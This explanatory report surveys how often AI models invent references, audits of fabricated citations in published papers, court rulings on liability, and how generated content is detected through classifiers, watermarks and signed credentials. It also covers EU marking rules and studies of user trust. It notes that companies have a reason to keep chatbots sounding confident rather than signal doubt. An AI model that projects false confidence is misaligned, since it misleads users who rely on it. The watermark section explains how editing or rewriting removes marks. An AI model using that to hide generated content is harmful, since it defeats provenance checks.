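| Model | Real | Partial match | Invented | Declined | Invented, excluding declined |
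|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 3.5% | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 2.9% | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 invented the fewest references of the five models because it declined more than half the time. When it did give a reference, it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to invent it.

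Other tests found much lower rates, and the task seems to matter as much as the model. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were invented, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh place in a list. A model asked for 22 papers on a new subject may run out of real ones it can find.

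The best result comes from physics. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked references that models suggested but a human expert did not. Gemini had invented 21 of 306, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 had invented none of 40. That sample is small, so ChatGPT Pro 5.5's true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 7%.

### Invented references in published papers

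Authors can remove a false reference before they publish, so these rates do not apply to published papers. Two large audits counted the false references that remained. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University took 2.47 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, and checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. They found 4,046 references to papers that did not exist, spread across 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had such a reference. The share had grown to one paper in 458 by 2025, and over the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026) reproduces much of the team's letter to *The Lancet*.

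Three reviewers checked a sample of the system's verdicts and put its precision at 91%, so about one in eleven flagged references was probably a false alarm. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. AI may not have produced all the fabricated references the system found. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, and says that changes in the archive's selection of journals may also have contributed to the rise.

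Zhao and colleagues searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and counted those they could not find. Some titles go unmatched for innocent reasons, such as a misread line, so the researchers used the rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the excess to hallucination. If 1% of titles had been unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% were unmatched now, they would count 0.4% as hallucinated. The method estimates the total number of hallucinated references but does not identify which ones they are.

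In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which hold papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It was 1.91% on SSRN, a similar archive for social science and law, and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references across the four for 2025, assuming the trend held through December.

For PubMed Central, the two audits differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues' rate for late 2025 is roughly one invented reference in 7,700, while the other audit's 0.27% is one in 370. Much of the gap may arise because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper often won't have. The excess in the other audit could also include errors that became more common for reasons unrelated to AI. The steep rise, which both audits found, is much better established than the rate itself.

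Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 invented citations in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). In the smaller field of computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE TS conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers the *Lancet* audit flagged remained uncorrected.

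### Who answers for false output

Judges hold the person who signs a court filing responsible for its errors, whichever tool produced them. Vaquill quotes several rulings from 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to law firms, and the appeals court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal suppliers. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

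On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that Google is directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) gives the case number as 26 O 869/26. The overviews had linked two publishing companies to scams, apparently because the system confused them with other firms. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

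German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement. The Munich court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they generate new content, whereas ordinary results list and quote sources. It also rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources (The Decoder, 2026).

The order is interim and comes from a court of first instance. It protects companies that an answer described falsely, but does not decide whether a user who relied on a false answer could claim compensation. In June, Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

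## Telling generated content from authentic content

An invented court case is both generated and false, but the two don't always go together. After a real arson attack in Golders Green, London, in March 2026, an AI-generated picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire circulated online. Authentic footage can also be given a false description. When Full Fact asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about an authentic 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia, Grok wrongly placed the fire in Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks on Israel.

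Checking whether a picture is generated therefore takes different evidence from checking whether its caption is true. Detection tools look for traces of a generator or for a record of where a file came from. Neither would have shown that the fire was in Saudi Arabia, but finding the original 2022 video could have.

### How well people do

People's accuracy at telling generated images from real ones ranges from near chance to about 85%, and seems to depend heavily on which images they see. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a web experiment in which 165 users completed 233 sessions of 20 images each. The 120 images were deliberately difficult, and the generated ones came from the commercial generator Midjourney. Users got 54% right on average, against 50% for guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. With about 4,660 judgements, the four-point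 advantage is probably not luck, but it is too small to be very useful.

People did far better in an experiment with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Participants saw one portrait at a time and had to call it real or AI, as *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* describes. According to a reanalysis of the data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), they recognised 85.7% of the real photographs and 84.7% of the generated portraits (80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o and 88.9% of those from Imagen 3). Both rates are important because someone who called every portrait AI would catch all the generated ones but misjudge every real one.

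The two experiments used different generators and pictures of different difficulty, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of either difference. About two-thirds of the participants in the portrait study said they had looked for a painting-like appearance. They could not use that clue on pictures from a generator without that look. The portraits came from models available in July 2025 (*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 2026), so people may do worse on pictures from newer models.

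*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) reviews controlled experiments and finds that people's accuracy at telling generated media from authentic media often approaches chance as generators improve. It also points out that most of these experiments give people a fixed set of images to judge alone. Online, people can look for the source or ask others, as they do on r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users examine suspicious pictures together.

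Generated text seems no easier to recognize. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country experiment with images, audio and text in which participants often performed at or below chance. A score reliably below 50% would mean that people were relying on misleading clues, for example by treating fluent prose as a sign of a human author.

More confident people tend to be more accurate, but with many exceptions. In the portrait study, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.379 across 1,667 participants.

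Training can help people tell generated images from real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with analysts employed by the US government in 2024. They judged images before and after a 30-minute session in which an expert pointed out patterns in 50 generated and seven real images, and they became better at distinguishing the two. Earlier training had helped people detect deepfakes but had not made them better at recognising real images. Teaching people only what fakes look like may leave them suspicious of genuine photographs.

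### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to tell generated content from authentic content. Its developers collect and label real and generated items, then train a network on them to estimate the probability that a new item is generated. They also choose a threshold above which the program flags an item. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more generated items.

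Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that text classifiers from detection services such as Pangram look for habits of phrasing. For example, AI models overuse the word "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". A person who writes like that risks being falsely accused of using AI.

A classifier has the advantage of needing no help from the company that made the generator. However, it learns the traces left by the generators in its training examples, and a new generator may leave different ones. The automatic evaluators of generated images go out of date in the same way. Compression and resizing can also blur the fine pixel patterns that a classifier relies on, and cropping removes part of the evidence. In text, paraphrasing changes the wording that a detector depends on. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a person made the item.

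General-purpose models can also act as detectors when asked whether a picture is generated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* found that the best of them now beat young adults on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The models were still less well calibrated than the young adults, so a model's stated confidence of 95% deserves some caution. Success on portraits is also weak evidence that the models can detect generated street scenes or documents.

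### Watermarks in pictures

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator's owner adds on purpose. Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-known system. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes the version for images, in which an encoder slightly changes the finished picture and a matching decoder later checks for those changes. Because the encoder is separate from the generator, it can mark the output of any image model, and OpenAI now uses it for pictures from ChatGPT.

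SynthID's watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* says that the designers also meant it to survive resizing and compression, but this doesn't establish how often it does. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

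### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, since there are no pixels to alter. After "The weather today was cold and", a model may give "grey" and "overcast" about the same probability, and an ordinary system uses a random number to choose between them. A watermarking system instead calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation for each word and count how often the text matches it.

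Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains two ways to watermark generated text. The green-list method uses the preceding text to choose a "green" list of words, then makes those words somewhat more likely to appear. The other method is SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude. According to Anthropic, it changes only the source of the randomness in word choice, so over many sentences "grey" and "overcast" appear about as often as they would without the watermark.

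Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* illustrates detection with a passage that has eight swappable words. In the marked version, seven of them match the key, compared with four in ordinary text. This result is suggestive but not conclusive, because if each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching, seven or more will match in 9 of 256 passages, or 3.5%. With 70 matches among 80 swappable words, the share is the same, but the probability of at least that many matches by chance is less than one in a hundred billion.

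Editing weakens the mark. If someone rewrites the longer passage so that half of its 80 choices no longer depend on the key, the untouched half still gives about 35 matches and the rewritten half about 20, or 55 in total. Ordinary text reaches 55 or more about once in 1,900 passages, so the mark is still fairly clear. The same editing leaves five or six matches in the passage with eight choices. Ordinary text reaches six or more about 14% of the time, so the mark is effectively gone. A complete rewrite removes the mark from a text of any length.

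Watermarks are also weaker in factual passages. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermarking system has no alternatives to choose from. Lists of dates, doses and names, where errors matter most, are therefore among the hardest texts to trace. But a system that doesn't change such words has little opportunity to introduce errors. Anthropic found no effect on content in its tests, and cites a trial in which Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and saw no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. However, users' ratings would probably not reveal a small change in accuracy.

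### Signed records of origin

The third approach is to attach a signed note to the file, usually following the Content Credentials standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The program that creates or edits a picture records what it did and adds a cryptographic signature. Software can then check who signed the note and whether anyone has altered it since. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, so a credential can support a claim that a photograph is real or reveal that a picture is generated.

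A credential's valid signature is very hard to forge, so the main practical problem is losing the credential. OpenAI warns that uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the format or taking a screenshot can remove or break it. It is also easy to remove on purpose. OpenAI has attached credentials to its images since 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID, a watermark that gives less detail but is more likely to survive, so that some signal might remain when the credential is lost.

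A missing mark proves very little about whether a picture or text was generated. If OpenAI's public checker finds neither a credential nor a watermark in a picture, it reports no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons Claude's output may have no detectable mark, including heavy editing, a very short passage and a file format that does not support marking. The content might also come from another company's model, whose marks Anthropic's detector cannot read.

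A watermark or credential doesn't prove that the content originated with AI. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word. Converting a file with Claude can also add a Claude credential. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could cite such a credential as proof that the picture is fake, even though it shows only that the file passed through Claude.

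Credentials from a camera are limited too, because they can show that the camera took a photograph but not that the scene in it was real. If someone photographs a generated picture on a good screen, the photograph could still carry valid credentials.

### Why most flagged images may be real

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the images it flags if few of the images it checks are generated. Suppose a detector catches 95% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 2% of 10,000 images are generated, it flags 190 of the 200 generated images and 490 of the 9,800 real ones. Of the 680 flagged images, 190 are generated, or about 28%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of generated images.

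| Share of images that are generated | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | Share of flagged images that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The general formula, for a detector that catches a share *s* of generated images and wrongly flags a share *f* of real ones, is

share of flagged images that are generated = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*)),

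where *p* is the share of all the images that are generated.

When generated images are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more fakes. If 2% of images are generated and a detector flags 5% of the real ones, catching every generated image would raise the share of flagged images that are generated only from 28% to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead would raise that share to about 79%.

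The same reasoning applies to people. If the participants in the portrait study were equally accurate on a collection in which 2% of the portraits were generated, only about 11% of the portraits they labelled as AI would actually be generated. Laboratory experiments usually include a much higher proportion of fakes, so their accuracy figures can make an accusation seem more reliable than it is.

A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the 2% case, if another detector with the same error rates also flags an image, and the two detectors' errors are independent, the probability that the image is generated rises from 28% to about 88%. Two classifiers trained on the same examples tend to share mistakes, so the second would add much less.

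### Chatbots asked whether a picture is real

Many people now ask a chatbot whether something they have seen is true. Full Fact tested how well this works in a trial separate from its audit of repeated questions. From February 2026, its reporters took false claims they were about to debunk, wrote a neutral question about each, and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

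Full Fact lists 33 errors that models made before it published its fact checks and six that they made afterwards. Fourteen of the 33 involve generated, fake or edited pictures and videos that at least one model took for real. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Another 11 involve photographs or footage of real scenes that a model misidentified. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier.

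The total is not an error rate, because one item on the list can cover several models and Full Fact does not say how many questions the models answered correctly. Full Fact also selected claims that were false and new, when little on the web contradicted them. The trial is good evidence that chatbots make serious mistakes about breaking news, but weak evidence of how often they do.

After Full Fact published its fact checks, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer, but two Gemini models still said a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Several answers cited Full Fact's articles, so the improvement probably came from those articles rather than from closer analysis of the pictures, and chatbots of this kind are most useful for images that someone else has already checked.

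OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The second objection matters because a model that cannot open the file has to judge it from the surrounding text. The trial may therefore be weak evidence of how well these models recognise generated images they can see, but it still resembles what happens when someone pastes a link and asks whether a post is true.

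Google objected that the models were out of date and said its Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. By then, though, Gemini could find Full Fact's articles.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as generated or manipulated, whether or not it is true. The article, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, also requires their methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible.

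The duty began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market before August until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this grace period has ended and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

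The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the marking rule does not cover source code, very short strings of characters or standard editing. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must label them in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, so a hidden watermark is not enough. They must also label generated text on matters of public interest, unless someone holds legal responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken control of it. People who use AI privately, for example to post a deepfake on social media without earning money from it, do not have to label the result.

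These rules would require a mark on the picture of the burning ambulances if a provider's system generated it after the duty took effect. They would not apply to the real video of the fire in Saudi Arabia, because no AI made it, although its false description could mislead people just as badly.

### How widely companies apply the marks

Many large developers have promised to mark their output. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply with the law, and 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission. The 103 that signed the section for providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney and Grok's developer, xAI, do not appear on the published list. Companies that have not signed must still show in some other way that they comply with the law.

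Signatures do not show what share of online pictures and texts carry a working mark. Much of that material is older than the rules, and the law does not require anyone to label it retroactively. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer may also be able to skip a marking step that is separate from the model.

Anthropic's December list shows text watermarks for all 19 Claude models it covers, but the company warns that six older models may not mark text reliably when developers change certain settings. It applies the marks worldwide because it has no dependable way to limit them to Europe. OpenAI extended its marks to audio in July 2026 and to text in the EU in October.

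The code's watermarking threshold leaves out short texts, including many social media posts. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts.

Checking is much easier for files than for text. Anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF to OpenAI's checker, and Anthropic has a free tool that reads its credentials. Anthropic's detector for watermarked text is in private preview, open to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations. A teacher with a suspicious essay would have to guess which company's model may have produced it, then get access to that company's detector.

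## Studies of how far users trust and check the output

The harm a false answer does depends on whether the user believes it. Researchers call accepting false answers over-reliance and rejecting true ones under-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found signs of both. Participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Making all users more trusting, or less, therefore reduces one failure but increases the other. Users need to trust a system about as much as its reliability warrants.

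### What people say about their trust

The British consumer group Which? had the polling company Yonder survey 4,189 UK adults online from 10 to 14 September 2025. Of the respondents, 51% used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users said they trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources.

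In the same month, Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to see a professional. Perplexity scored 71%, Google's AI Overviews 70%, Gemini 69%, Copilot 68%, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. ChatGPT therefore came second to last, although almost half of the AI users in the survey used it, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

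The figures behind what Which? calls a "worrying mismatch" between trust and quality don't measure the same thing. The 47% is a share of people, and the 64% is a score that could fall if an accurate answer left out a warning. "Reasonable" trust in a tool that usually answers well may even be justified. The individual mistakes are stronger evidence. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, which is not true for UK residents, who don't need a visa. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder after bad work, which could put the customer in breach of contract.

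Many Americans who get news from chatbots seem unsure whether it is true. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,153 US adults from 18 to 24 August 2025. In the survey, 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75% never did. Among those who did, 33% generally found it difficult to determine what was true, 24% found it easy and 42% weren't sure. About half at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. That share was 59% among adults under 30 and 36% among those aged 65 and over. Younger people may notice more errors, or they may just be more suspicious.

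More people are using chatbots for health questions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking poll in which 32% of US adults had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for health information in the past year. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports a Pew survey of 5,111 US adults, in which 22% got such information from chatbots at least sometimes and 85% got it from doctors and other providers. These figures measure use, and people may use a chatbot without trusting it much.

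How much people say they trust a model is also a poor guide to how often they follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people of true or false answers to scientific reasoning questions. Participants who received feedback on the right answers judged the assistants' accuracy fairly well. Yet after one assistant had made four errors in a row, it still persuaded people 61% of the time, despite their low opinion of it.

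### Judging an answer by reading it

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones without looking anything up. The 301 participants, recruited in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

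The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The explanations evidently left out much of what those probabilities could reveal about likely errors.

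A second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Wording also strongly affected confidence, which was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure" and highest for those that began "I am sure".

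Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising but only a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The questions were hard enough that the models got only 50% to 63% right, so people who assume that chatbots are usually right would look more overconfident here than in ordinary use. That low accuracy does not explain the poor AUC scores, because AUC does not depend on the share of answers that are right.

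### Explanations and links

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could check an AI assistant's answers. The 308 US participants each received eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The assistant gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. The first two columns of figures show how often participants' final answers were correct. The last two combine those results to estimate how often participants would be correct with an assistant that is right half the time and with one that is right 90% of the time, assuming that people would treat both the same way.

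| What the assistant gave | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall, assistant right 50% of the time | Overall, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped people whether the assistant was right or wrong, so explanations alone are more helpful than links alone only if the assistant is right more than about 75% of the time. Wrong explanations misled people less when they contradicted themselves. One claimed that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's people, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's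 share roughly half.

The experiment also offers some evidence that a model can improve people's accuracy. On each question, fewer than half of the 50 people in a pilot without AI answered correctly, compared with 67% to 80% of those who saw a right answer from the assistant. But the pilot used different people, and the researchers kept only the questions that pilot participants had done badly on, so some of the low scores may have been due to chance. When the assistant gave a wrong answer, only 17% to 32% of people answered correctly, so the benefit depends on the assistant being right much more often than the user. The experiment on political knowledge mentioned earlier, in which chatbots taught people as much as their own searches did, is cleaner evidence of a benefit.

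The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, but a chatbot's links can be worse. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI search answers on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Adding references increased trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, that citations increased trust. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot questions of their own choosing and rated each answer from 1 to 10. One citation raised trust about as much as five. In this study, though, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The random links came from other participants' questions, so they may have been easier to recognise as wrong than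 a convincing invented reference.

### How often people check

Ding and colleagues found that participants used the mouse to check a citation in 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one. Hovering over a citation displayed its web address, so some of these checks may have involved no reading. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people clicked at least one link in 22% to 28% of cases and were no more likely to do so when the assistant was wrong.

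Ding and colleagues found lower trust among people who checked, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced trust. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

These rates come from laboratory studies. Paid participants who know they are being studied may check more than people do at home, or they may check less because nothing they care about depends on the answer. Measuring the rate in ordinary use would require the companies' logs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February, notes that researchers have limited access to such data.

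The same review finds that people may follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In a randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Effort probably matters outside the experiment too, since people often use a chatbot to avoid reading several web pages.

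### Expressed doubt and warnings

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether displaying a model's uncertainty helps people answer hard medical questions. Their 192 participants had degrees but no medical jobs. Each saw eight answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could open links or search the web. A quarter saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about them.

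None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants answered 65.7% of questions correctly without one, 61.7% with the single score, 64.6% with the scores for each step and 64.8% with the shaded words, and these differences were not statistically significant. The shaded words made people agree with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without a display. The scores for each step made people search the web on 24.7% of questions instead of 34.2%, apparently because some took a detailed display of doubt as a substitute for checking.

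Without any display, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers. They could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, since they scored above the 50% they would have got by always following the model. The displays may have failed because the uncertainty scores were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident.

The exact wording of a hedge may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

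In a preregistered experiment on warnings about AI in general, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the usual line "AI can make mistakes" or a set of cards describing particular risks with examples. Everyone then looked at five health conversations with a chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.13 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards, a small to medium effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

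The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health information. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew more about AI gained confidence from the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking lost some. The experiment measured attitudes a few minutes after the warning, so it does not show whether anyone later relied on fewer wrong answers or merely became warier of right ones. Every group saw a warning, so the experiment also can't show whether the usual warning line has any effect.

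### Three remedies and their costs

Companies and consumer groups often tell users to check the output. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all mentioned checking when they replied to Which?, and Which? advises people to demand sources and get a second opinion. The experiment with links supports this advice, provided that the links are good. But when links were added to an explained answer, participants took an average of 13 seconds longer if the assistant was right and 23 seconds longer if it was wrong. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they would spend about 24 more minutes per hundred questions and get about two more answers correct. That is worth the time for questions about drug doses or tax deadlines, but most people would not think so for trivia.

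Some users also lack the knowledge to check the output. Zhou and colleagues note that people who ask about their health often can't judge a medical answer reliably, so they may need to decide beforehand whether to ask a chatbot. People with the expertise and a professional duty to check don't always do so, as the lawyers who filed invented cases showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that checking skills may decline as people use AI, citing a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of working with it.

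The second remedy is to make systems signal doubt, which grading with confidence targets would encourage. Chatbots seem to do this too rarely. Computer Weekly reports that in the Open Data Institute's test on public services, models rarely indicated that they couldn't answer a question. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that honest wording about doubt could help, but the medical experiment found no gain in accuracy from any of its displays.

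Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertain passages lowered users' trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, even when the display also marked passages in which the model had high confidence. People who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answers, so it seems to have put them off rather than made them investigate. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to keep their chatbots sounding confident.

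That reason may be weaker if users find out which answers were right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants learned whether a chatbot had been correct and then rated their willingness to use it again. Ratings averaged 3.58 after right answers and 1.76 after wrong ones, and the type of factuality indicator the chatbot displayed made no significant difference. But in ordinary use, many people never learn that an answer was wrong, so they may keep trusting a confident chatbot.

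The third remedy, independent testing, doesn't require users to do anything while reading an answer. Elena Simperl, the Open Data Institute's director of research, called for more independent benchmarks and more public testing, according to Computer Weekly. At a launch event for the institute's research, Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact argued that tests of trustworthiness should start from the needs of people who depend on the answers, not from what the technology can do. ChatGPT is popular but scored low in the Which? test, which suggests that people can't rely on popularity alone when choosing a tool.

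Testing costs money and has to be repeated whenever the products change. A score also doesn't show whether a particular answer is bad. It could still help users choose a tool or decide which subjects not to use it for, but none of these experiments tested whether people who see such scores make better choices.
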